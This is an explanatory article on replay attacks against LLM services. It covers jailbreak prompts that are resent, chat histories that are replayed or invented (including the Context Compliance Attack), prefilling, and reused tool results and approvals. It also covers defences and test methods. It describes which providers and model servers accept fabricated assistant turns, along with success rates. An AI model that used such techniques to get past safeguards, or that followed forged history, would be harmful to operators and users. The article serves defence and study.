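# Replay attacks on applications built on large language models

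## What is replayed, and why an LLM service accepts it

In a replay attack, someone keeps a copy of a message that a system once accepted and sends it again where it should no longer count. The term comes from network security, where the message is typically a payment order or a login. It also applies to LLM applications, which pass users' messages to a large language model (LLM), often with tools and private data attached. The operator, who runs the application, is usually a different company from the provider that hosts the model. An attacker may replay a jailbreak, which is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or the operator forbids. The attacker may also replay a whole conversation in which a jailbreak succeeded, the output of a tool, an access key, or a person's approval of some action.

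### A payment order sent twice

*A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks*, Syverson's 1994 paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, gives a small example. Ann signs a request to move money between two accounts, using a key that only she knows. A machine checks the signature and makes the transfer. Eve copies the request on its way and sends it again later. She cannot forge Ann's signature, but the copy carries a genuine one, so the money moves a second time.

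Ann's signature provides integrity, the assurance that a message is what its claimed author produced, unaltered. Eve's copy passes that test, but the machine lacks freshness, the assurance that a message belongs to the present exchange and has not been used before. The usual remedy is a nonce, a value that the receiver accepts only once. Ann writes a number into the order before signing it, and the bank records the number when it pays and refuses any later order that contains it. According to the definitions collected in the *nonce* entry of NIST, the US standards institute, a nonce can be a random value, a timestamp or a sequence number. The number must be part of the signed text, or Eve could replace it with a new one. The bank must also remember which numbers it has accepted, or rely on timestamps and allow a short window in which a copy still works.

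A nonce is also not enough on its own. Suppose Ann's order carries a nonce but does not name the bank, and she has accounts at two. Eve can intercept the unused order and deliver it to the wrong bank, which accepts it because it has not seen the nonce before. The remedy is binding, which means tying a message to the account, session, task or action for which it is valid. Syverson points out that freshness checks only help against old messages, and that tying a message to one run of a protocol only helps against messages from other runs. An attacker can also misuse a message inside the run it came from. A receiver therefore needs several assurances at once, which *Attacking Authentication Protocols* lists: the message is recent, it was created for a particular purpose, and the claimed sender created it.

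Definitions of a replay attack differ on who the attacker can be. NIST's entry focuses on an attacker who captures login and access information and uses it to pose as somebody else. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) also counts repetition by the message's original sender. This wider definition fits LLM applications better because the person who resends a jailbroken conversation is often the person who had it, in which case there is no eavesdropping to prevent.

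The analogy with Ann's order fails in one respect. Her first payment was legitimate, whereas a jailbreak is wrong even the first time. A nonce on every request would stop Eve from submitting a captured request twice, but it wouldn't stop a user from pasting last week's jailbreak into a new request, because the new request gets its own nonce.

### What one chat request contains

A customer might ask an online shop's assistant where a parcel is, and then ask to change the delivery address. To answer the second request, the shop's software sends the model the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier messages, and the customer's new message, in that order. Each earlier message has a role label, such as "user" for the customer or "assistant" for the model. The earlier messages also include a tool result, which is whatever the shop's tracking program returned when the model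 called it. The earlier messages and tool results together make up the chat history.

The software has to send all of this because the model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". In a conversation with ten user messages, the model therefore receives the first one ten times. OpenAI's documentation uses the word "replaying" for sending earlier output back. Because chat normally works by repeating old messages, a defender cannot treat the repetition as a sign of an attack.

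The role labels do not prove who wrote each message. Before the model processes the bundle, software flattens it into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model works with), following a format called a chat template. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that only special markers in that sequence separate the operator's instructions from a user's request or a tool's output. The model's architecture does not separate them. An "assistant" label therefore shows only how whoever assembled the request labeled the text, and the model has no record of its own to check it against.

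Providers document this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using ones that came from Claude, the company's model. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) Models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation reject a request that ends with an assistant message for the model to continue, but the caller can still write the assistant messages before that point.

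Letting a developer who controls the whole request supply any chat history is reasonable. It becomes a problem when an operator gives end users the same freedom by accepting whatever history their browser or app sends. Client-supplied history is chat history that the caller sends and the service accepts without checking that it happened. Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack exploited this lack of checking by sending an invented exchange.

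### Three things called "stateless"

Engineers call the model, the service's interface and its safety filter "stateless", so readers can easily mistake a true statement about one for a statement about another.

The model is stateless in the sense just described. Nothing an operator configures changes that.

Whether the caller must resend the conversation history depends on the API's design. Anthropic's Messages API is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full history each time, but a beta feature called message threads lets the API hold the conversation until five minutes after its last request. OpenAI's Conversations API stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a lasting identifier. The model itself still has no memory of earlier requests. According to *New: Responses API feature*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the service puts the stored items in front of the new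 input on each request. OpenAI's billing is consistent with this, since the company charges for all the earlier input tokens again at every turn when a developer chains responses together.

A stateless filter evaluates each request alone, while a stateful defence also uses a record of earlier requests, sessions or accounts. A service can store every conversation for months and still run a stateless filter. If someone resends yesterday's successful jailbreak from a new account, that filter will probably let it through again.

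A filter that reads only the newest message in a request will miss a jailbreak earlier in the history. Reading all forty messages catches more, but a stateless filter discards them after the check, so it cannot detect that somebody else sent the same forty messages an hour ago.

### What attackers can record and send again

Six kinds of object recur. For each, somebody or something holds a copy, and the service accepts that copy on an assumption that held when the object was new. (An agent, in the table, is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools.)

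| Recorded object | Who holds the copy | Mistaken assumption behind accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt that worked as a jailbreak | Its author, and anyone who received or found it | This request has nothing to do with earlier ones |
| Whole conversation | The user who had it, and anyone who obtained the transcript | The assistant messages came from this model, in this user's conversation |
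| Saved agent session | The operator's storage, and anyone with access to it | The task, the permissions and the outside world are as they were at the time of saving |
| Tool result | Caches, queues and recovery logs in the operator's software | A true result belongs to the task now in progress |
| Credential, such as an API key | Its owner, and any thief who copied it | Whoever presents the key is its owner |
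| Approval of an action | The agent, or the component that issues permissions | Each new request for the action has its own approval |

The replays in the lower rows can happen without an attacker. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tool results that are genuine and unaltered but reach an agent in a context where they are no longer valid. Its threat model treats a malicious party and a faulty component as equivalent, because a cache that restores the wrong entry does the same damage as a person who plants it.

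An agent can reuse a user's approval even when every individual check works. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay and gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use permission and the money moves, but the acknowledgement gets lost on the way back. The agent asks again, the system issues a new single-use permission, and a second $500 leaves the account. Both transfers relied on the same user decision, although each permission was used only once.

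### Where a chat history comes from

Whole conversations need a further distinction, because the origin of a history decides which defence can catch it.

An attacker may invent a conversation, writing the assistant's side by hand. The conversation then lacks integrity, because no model produced those words. If the service signed its own messages, it could detect the forgery by the missing signature.

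A recording from the same service is harder to detect. Every word is authentic, and a signature on each message would verify, just as Ann's did on the second copy of her order. But the conversation belongs to another account or ended last month, and the service can establish that only by checking freshness or binding.

An attacker can also record a history on one model and send it to another. A model wrote the assistant messages, but not the model that now receives them under the "assistant" label. A signature check can't distinguish this history from an invented one, because the receiving service signed neither. It may well be harder than an invented history to catch with a filter for clumsy or implausible assistant messages, because the text is real model output. Any messages the attacker edits become closer to invented ones.

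### The AATMF entry

The *Conversation Replay Attack* entry in AATMF (the Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) defines the conversation case. An attacker obtains the opening of a conversation in which a model had become compliant and supplies it as the history of a new API call, so the new conversation starts in the compliant state. The entry attributes the weakness to the list of messages, which has no nonce, validated timestamp or sequence check. According to the entry, replay deserves attention separately from the jailbreak it carries because people can repeat and share a success once it is recorded.

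The paper's broad definition covers histories that the attacker got through sharing, through a leak or by "constructing" them. It therefore groups invented conversations with recorded ones, although they need different defences. The paper also claims that LLM APIs have no replay protection, which fits APIs that take the history from the client better than those that keep the conversation on the server. One of its recommendations is to run safety classification on the entire history, "not just the latest turn".

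AATMF scores the technique at 205. That counts as "High", a band from 200 to 249 in AATMF's *Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2026). The score is not a measurement. The entry reports no trial and no success rate. As AATMF's *About · the framework & the group* sets out, Kai Aizen and Avraham Shemesh, who founded the small independent research group behind the catalogue, compute scores from rated factors:

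$$\text{Risk} = \frac{L \cdot I \cdot E}{6} \times \frac{D}{6} \times R \times C$$

Likelihood, impact, exploitability, detectability and recoverability each get a rating from 1 to 5, and the cost factor C ranges from 0.5 to 2.0. With every factor at its maximum, the formula as printed gives about 174. It cannot yield 205, or any other score in the High and Critical bands, so either the formula or the scores must be wrong. AATMF cautions that scores vary with the deployment. The entry is useful for its definition and list of countermeasures, and a defender can ignore the score.

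### Why duplicate detection fits language badly

Network equipment can easily discard repeated packets because the sender's software numbers them, so a packet whose number has already arrived is a copy. People don't number the messages they write. An operator could instead compute a fingerprint of each incoming message and refuse any message whose fingerprint is already on file, but this would block some legitimate messages and let some replays through.

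Rejecting every repeated request would often block honest users, who paste the same template every morning, ask the same question about opening hours, and press "send" again when the connection drops. Software also repeats requests. Anthropic advises developers to resend a request, or report the failure, if the answer comes back in the wrong format. Agents repeat calls even without being told to. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 agent trials in which the outcome of an action was left uncertain, and the agents frequently issued an equivalent call again.

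The attacker can easily avoid detection by paraphrasing a request, because a conventional fingerprint changes completely if even one character changes. The operator can compare meanings instead, but then has to decide how similar two requests must be to count as a replay, and legitimate questions on a sensitive subject will also be similar in meaning.

A service cannot reliably recognise a replay from the model's output either. A model normally picks each token by weighted chance (sampling), so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. A recorded input that worked once may fail on the second attempt and work on the fifth, so an operator who tests a captured jailbreak once and gets a refusal has learned little about whether it still works.

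Exact matching works better for keys and permissions, because software generates them and copies are identical. But it can identify only the key or permission, not what the user meant to authorise with it, so a $500 transfer that the user confirmed once could be made twice.

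## Jailbreak prompts that circulate, and filters built from captured copies

In the simplest replay, someone copies a jailbreak that worked, pastes it into a new conversation and adds their own question. The model writes every reply in the new conversation, so the request contains no invented or borrowed assistant messages, and a service that signed its replies would not detect the attack. The operator can still recognise the text if somebody has captured an earlier copy.

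### Public jailbreaks in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how jailbreak prompts spread. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, using tags that users had attached and some checking by hand. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

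Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, although 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. To find copies and edited versions, the researchers sorted the prompts into 131 groups by edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and prompts in a typical small group passed between two accounts over 42 days. The larger groups circulated for 208 days on average and reached 24 accounts. The researchers attribute this to people passing on prompts that work. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

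A defender who watched only public websites would have learned of some prompts late. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers also found Discord users asking each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues combined five from each of the eleven largest groups with 390 forbidden questions and sent each combination five times. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the set included requests for legal and financial advice that the model rarely refused. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for questions about illegal activity, of which the model answered 5% without a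 jailbreak and 52% with an average one. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, and the best reached 91% on Google's PaLM 2.

The researchers repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5, adding a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
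|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The November version was no stricter about the bare questions, but it refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. If so, the safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak text, not the harmful question. It also depended heavily on exact wording. Random typing errors in 5% of the words brought the best prompt's success rate back up from 47.7% to 77.8%, and errors in 10% of the words brought it to 85.7%.

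These figures are out of date because they describe models from 2023, but known jailbreaks still work on some models. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) sent 70 of them to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 1,239 harmful requests, the models complied on average about 44% of the time with no jailbreak and 73% of the time with the best single prompt. That same prompt succeeded only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The study provides little evidence about commercial services, which put filters in front of the model and don't publish the details.

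### Conversations reused as scripts

A recorded attack can also run over several messages. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Each had up to 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window to get an answer to a harmful request, and up to three people tried each request. Human reviewers and an automated classifier then checked the apparent successes.

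The targets were four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Automated attacks that used a single message had a reported success rate of zero against one of them, CYGNET, but the red-teamers succeeded against it on 70.4% of 240 requests. Against the other three defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. About 92% of their successes on these requests took more than one message, and the average success took 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence. The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven because people had several turns and the automated attacks had one.

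The project produced a large early collection of jailbreak conversations written by people, with 2,912 prompts in 537 successful conversations. The researchers published the user and system messages but removed the model's replies. Anyone who replays one of these conversations sends the same messages in order, whatever the new model answers. The original red-teamer was reacting to the replies, so the third message may refer to an offer that the new model never made. The 70% is therefore the success rate of people improvising, and replayed messages could succeed much less often. An attacker who also kept the assistant's replies, and can supply them as history, avoids this problem.

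Scripts are still hard to catch for a filter that scores one message at a time, because each message may look harmless. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites Li's collection in arguing that a detector must consider the whole dialogue. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a newer benchmark, the advantage of multi-turn jailbreaks over single messages grew with the number of turns. It reached 44.8% at six turns in the five request categories where single messages did worst.

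### How well recorded attacks carry over to other models

Two public competitions, both targeting agents, provide much better evidence on replay than the chat studies, because the organisers kept the successful attacks and sent them again.

The first competition ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the 44 scenarios, and with ten attacks per scenario, the rate was close to 100% for most models. The recorded attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

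*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The recorded text arrives in a tool result rather than the user's message, but the attacker is still reusing words that worked before. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

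How well an attack transferred to other models depended mostly on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks recorded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks recorded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all the attacks, success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3. Defenders should therefore worry more about one leaked attack that beat a strong model than about many that beat weak ones.

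Many recorded attacks can stop working on a newer model. The set succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, it still succeeded 16% of the time, even though nobody in the competition had attacked that model.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit some general weakness in how models follow instructions to beat strong safety training. That seems plausible, but the competition could have produced part of the pattern, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer rates. The setting also made replays more likely to succeed, because every attack went back into the same prepared conversation, with the same tools, that its author had seen while writing it. A real operator's application would differ from the one where the attack was recorded.

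A recorded attack often failed the second time, even on the model where it had first succeeded. On the Claude and GPT models, repeat attempts succeeded 50% of the time or somewhat more often.

### The arithmetic of sending a prompt again

An attacker can respond to a failed replay by sending the same prompt again. Suppose a prompt works on 2% of sends, and each send is independent of the others. All 100 sends fail with probability 0.98 to the power of 100, so the chance of at least one success is

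$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

If a model refuses a jailbreak prompt 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends the prompt ten times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends it 149 times has a 95% chance. That refusal rate is therefore poor protection against someone who can send the prompt without limit.

Repeated sends of the same prompt can fail to be independent for several reasons. The simplest case is a model that always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling. Shukla and colleagues ran their models this way to keep the behaviour fixed. A prompt that fails once under that setting fails every time, so sending it 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

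The formula always overestimates the attacker's chance of success when the 2% is an average over prompts that work at different rates. Suppose one prompt in ten works 20% of the time and the other nine never work. The average is 2%, but an attacker who picks one of the ten at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding, which is roughly the chance of picking the prompt that works. The repeat rate of about 50% in the competition is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that every attack works half the time, or that half of them work reliably and the rest succeeded once by luck. Each attack was repeated only once, so the results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

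The success rate can also change between sends. In a small test on xAI's Grok, Shukla and colleagues found that success varied with the model's settings and the time of day. An operator may also suspend the account after the fifth attempt, which requires a filter that tracks accounts.

Competition results are easy to misuse in this formula. Participants succeeded on 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but those attempts include every failed draft, so someone replaying a finished attack starts from a much higher rate. The 2025 figures for one and ten attacks don't measure the effect of resending either, since the benchmark holds about 107 attacks per scenario and the ten were presumably all different.

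### Matching new requests against captured ones

A filter that matches captured text gives the same result for the same text every time, so once it catches a prompt, sending that prompt unchanged 100 times gains nothing. AATMF includes a database of known jailbreak conversations among its detection measures but gives no method for matching against it. Operators can choose from several methods, and those that catch more rewording require more computation or produce more false alarms.

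The filter that needs the least computation uses an exact hash, the conventional kind of fingerprint, computed from the text. The operator checks each new message against the stored hashes of captured attacks. Dziemian and colleagues used such hashes to remove duplicate entries from their competition data. False alarms are rare for long jailbreaks. Those in the 2023 collection averaged 555 tokens, and two people will not write the same 555 tokens by accident. But a hash of the whole message misses even a faithful copy if the attacker adds a new question at the end, which is how people normally use a jailbreak. Hashing each paragraph separately fixes that, though a single typo still prevents a match for its paragraph.

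Near-duplicate hashes tolerate small edits. In one common version, MinHash, software breaks the text into every run of, say, five consecutive words. It then compares the set of runs *A* from the captured prompt with the set *B* from the new message:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity *J* of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Comparing full sets would be slow, so the software applies a hash function to every run in each text and keeps only the smallest value. The two texts have the same smallest value with probability *J*. Repeating this with about 100 hash functions gives a short list of values for each text, and the share of positions where the two lists agree estimates *J*.

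For a 500-word jailbreak with a 20-word question attached, *J* is about 0.96, so the added question barely lowers it. Editing the jailbreak has a larger effect, because each changed word alters up to five runs. If the changes are spread out, changing 1% of the words lowers *J* to about 0.90, 5% to 0.60, and 10% to 0.33. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.5 would catch the first two and miss the third. Edit distance handles typing errors better, because it counts one wrong letter as a small change, whereas that letter alters every run containing the word. However, it requires a separate comparison with every stored prompt. Neither method is much use against a thorough rewrite.

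Embeddings are meant for rewrites. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows *u* and *v* and measures how closely they point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Both competition teams used embeddings to find attacks built on a common template. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Dziemian and colleagues linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8. Their largest cluster had 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used a stricter cut-off of 0.9 and also found templates that worked across many scenarios with small changes.

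Those teams were sorting texts they already knew to be attacks. A filter must separate attacks from everything else users write, which is harder. Shen and colleagues mapped their 15,140 prompts by embedding and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and role-play. A filter that accepts loose matches to known jailbreaks would block people who want to play a character, while one that requires close matches would miss rewritten jailbreaks.

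### Training a filter on variants of a few captured attacks

A classifier can learn which differences matter instead of relying on a single similarity score. General-purpose classifiers did poorly on the jailbreaks of 2023. Of the three external filters that Shen and colleagues tried, the best lowered the average success rate by 9 percentage points and the worst by 2. Shen and colleagues attributed the poor results to the filters' training data.

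*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that starts from a captured attack. The method assumes that an operator can't always stop a harmful answer while the model is producing it, but can find it afterwards. The operator then gives the prompt that produced it to a second language model, which writes many variants in the same style that make other harmful requests. The operator retrains the input filter on these variants and ordinary user queries, then deploys it.

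The experiment used six jailbreak strategies, including one that escalates over several turns. The researchers trained each filter on a few successful examples of a strategy and up to 1,000 machine-generated variants. They then tested it on new attacks of the same form, and separately on a modified form of the strategy that was not in the training data. The harmful requests differed between the training and test sets, so the filter could not succeed by memorising topics. The filter protected three models in turn: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

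With one captured example per strategy, the retrained filter reduced the success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on modified forms. It did better than four other methods that used the same captured attacks. Search patterns written by a language model cut the success rate on attacks of the same form more than fifteenfold from one example, but they lost much more of their effect on modified forms than the filter did, as did a simple classifier working on embeddings. Much of the filter's improvement came from training on machine-made variants. When it was trained only on repeated copies of the captured examples, attacks of both kinds together still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% after training on the full set of variants.

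The retrained filter refused only slightly more everyday queries than the original. Peng and colleagues note that this result deserves less weight because the retrained filter had been trained on queries from the same collection as the test queries, and the original filter probably had not.

The 93.6% figure comes from tests on variations of six strategies already represented in the filter's training, so it is good evidence about modified versions of known jailbreaks but not about new kinds of attack. The method also requires at least one attack to succeed first. That is tolerable when a single harmful answer does little damage, but Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one answer could do serious harm. *Rapid Poison* (2026) later showed that attackers can corrupt the filter's training by getting their own prompts into the collection of captured ones, so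 operators need to control what goes in.

### Replaying captured attacks as a test

Defenders can also replay attacks. Whenever the provider updates the model or someone edits the system prompt, an operator can rerun captured jailbreaks to check that old failures have not come back. Software engineers call this a regression test. It is probably the easiest way to use a captured attack, and it is worth doing even without a matching filter.

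The resending arithmetic also applies to a defender who is testing stored prompts. If a prompt works 2% of the time, ten test sends will all be refused 82% of the time, and the operator will wrongly conclude that the problem is gone. Ruling out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 149 refusals in a row. Few operators will do that for every stored prompt, so it makes sense to save the long runs for the attacks that could do the most damage.

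The rest of the setup, including the tools and any earlier messages, should stay as it was when the attack worked. A recorded script may fail just because the new model's replies changed the course of the conversation, and such a failure is weak evidence about the defence. The method for judging success should also stay the same. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that measured success rates change substantially with the judge, because judges use different thresholds for counting partial compliance as success. Where an attack is supposed to trigger an action, a program can check whether the agent called the tool with the forbidden values. Dziemian and colleagues did this in most of their scenarios and used a model to judge only the agent's written reply.

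The operator can also learn from sending harmless questions along with the captured text. If the application refuses to add 1 and 1, the filter has recognised the jailbreak's wording, and the model behind it may be no safer than before.

The choice of attacks can determine a test's result in advance. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues made public all worked on Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models they tested. An operator using one of those closed models would pass a test built from that set without adding any defences. Attacks recorded against resistant models would make the test harder, but organisers have good reason not to publish them. The 2025 team planned to keep its benchmark private, partly so that developers could not tune their models to it.

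Test sets also go out of date as attackers and models change, so Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a round in late 2025 and five more between early 2026 and August. But any recorded set contains only attacks that people wrote against earlier defences, so passing it does not show that a system can resist an attacker who adapts to its current defences.

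## Invented chat history: Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack

Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) showed in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* that a caller who can supply the assistant's side of a conversation can invent it instead of replaying a recording. They sent models a short chat history containing a made-up assistant message, in which the assistant seemed to have already started discussing a forbidden subject. The models tended to continue the discussion. The researchers called this the Context Compliance Attack.

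An invented history isn't strictly a replay, but it works for the same reason as a recorded one, because the service doesn't check that the conversation took place. Such a service will also accept a real conversation copied from another model, which the CHASE experiment tested.

### Eleven tasks, five tries each

Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models. They used 11 requests that safety training should block, ranging from a recipe for ricin to a profanity-filled rant about inflation. They tried each request up to five times on each model and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the forbidden content. They checked the outputs by hand. Results for twelve of the models follow.

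| Model | Tasks completed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Yi 1.5 34B, Gemini 2 Flash | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 8 |
| Phi-4 | 7 |
| o1 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B | 0 |

Microsoft's blog post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, which has almost the same title as the paper, has a slightly different table. It leaves out one of the 11 tasks, adds two models, and marks the attack as a success for pipe-bomb instructions on GPT-4.5, o3-mini and o1, where the paper marks a failure. Neither version explains the discrepancy, so individual results for those models are weak evidence. Both tables show the same overall pattern.

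The two Llama 2 models resisted every task, and the paper doesn't explain why. They may refuse a lot of requests in general, but nobody checked whether they would also turn down a harmless request with an invented history. They are not harder to jailbreak in general. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, a parallel study of invented history from the same month, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that two published single-message jailbreaks had success rates 67% and 99% lower on Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama 2 7B. Against Microsoft's invented history, the newer model did far worse. The two studies used different requests, but the reversal suggests that training a model to refuse known jailbreak wording does little to protect it from a false account of what it has already said.

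### What "any of five" leaves open

Resending raises the chance of success here too. If the tries are independent, a task that works 10% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and a task that works 45% of the time has a 95% chance. A success in the table could therefore mean that the task works every time or only occasionally. Russinovich and Salem don't give the rates, but they report that most tasks succeeded on the first try and that explicit sexual content sometimes took all five, so many of the rates are probably high.

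A failure is just as hard to interpret. An attack that works 45% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing five times in a row, so it might still work on the five tasks that o1 refused. The researchers don't say whether they ran the pipe bomb test twice, but if they did, the same kind of chance variation could explain the disagreement over its result.

Counting an attack as successful if any of five tries works is a reasonable way to test whether a persistent attacker can get through, because an attacker has no reason to stop after one refusal. But it is a poor way to compare defences, because a filter that halved the success rate per try, from 90% to 45%, would barely change the table.

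The paper also doesn't report how often the models fulfilled the same requests without an invented history. Some of them might have written the story about a fight, or the rant, when asked directly. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) makes this comparison on other requests, keeping the content of an attack fixed and changing only its presentation. On every model tested, the content succeeded most often as a series of invented past turns, less often as one block of text, and least often as a direct request. The single block still succeeded much more often than the direct request, so the content accounts for much of the attack's success and the invented turns add to it.

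Models can't be relied on to spot the forgery either. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked only to continue a conversation almost never point out that somebody has replaced an assistant message.

### Fabricated openings in 2026

In a close relative of the Context Compliance Attack, the caller ends the request with the first few words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Developers call this prefilling and have long used it for ordinary purposes, such as making a model answer in a particular data format. It also works as a jailbreak. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, explains this by citing research from 2024 which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If the caller has already written those tokens, the model is past the point where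 it would normally refuse.

Do's 2026 test used 14 variants of the attack, with 420 attempts on each model to obtain either malicious code or the operator's system prompt. The article gives the number of models as 11, but its results cover 10.

| Model | How the test reached it | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's Vertex AI | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google's Vertex AI | 8.3% |
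| Qwen3 32B | Self-hosted | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft's Azure | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | Self-hosted | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft's Azure | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google's Vertex AI | None: interface refused |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | None: interface refused |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Amazon Bedrock | None: interface refused |

These rates are lower than Microsoft's, but the two tests count successes differently. Do's figures are averages over single attempts, and they include variants that never worked on a given model. None of the basic openings worked on GPT-4o, for instance, and the attack succeeded only when the request looked like a formatting task. An attacker who knew that would skip the variants that fail. However, some of the successes were trivial. One published example of malicious code is a single line that displays a message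 box, of a kind common in web security tutorials.

The three zeros occurred because the interface blocked the requests before they reached the models. Llama 3.1 8B completed all 11 of Microsoft's tasks, and the researchers who first called the prefilling attack "sockpuppetting" reached 77% on the same model. Llama was safe in Do's test only because Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models for other companies, rejects any request that doesn't end with a user message. An operator who moved the model to its own server would lose that protection. Do found that three common programs for running models (Ollama, vLLM and TGI) accept fabricated openings unless the administrator adds a check.

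### Which providers refuse

OpenAI's own API also refuses these openings. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who told developers that the company would not offer prefilling because it gets around some of the safety training. Yet the test reached two OpenAI models with fabricated openings through Azure, using a proxy. Google's Vertex AI accepts them for Gemini but refuses them for the newer Claude models. Anthropic dropped support with the Claude 4.6 generation, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned in October that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on its successor, Haiku 5.5, for this and other reasons. Operators therefore need to test the exact route they use to reach a model, and test it again after changing providers.

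Do recommends that every service reject requests ending in an assistant message, and claims, a little optimistically, that this has no effect on normal use. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that legitimate conversations in Agno, a toolkit for building agents, sometimes ended that way and the requests failed. Agno's developers had to change the software to add a user message to the end automatically, which lets the request through with the assistant message still in the history.

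The rule also does nothing against the Context Compliance Attack, whose history ends with a user message, as ordinary conversations do.

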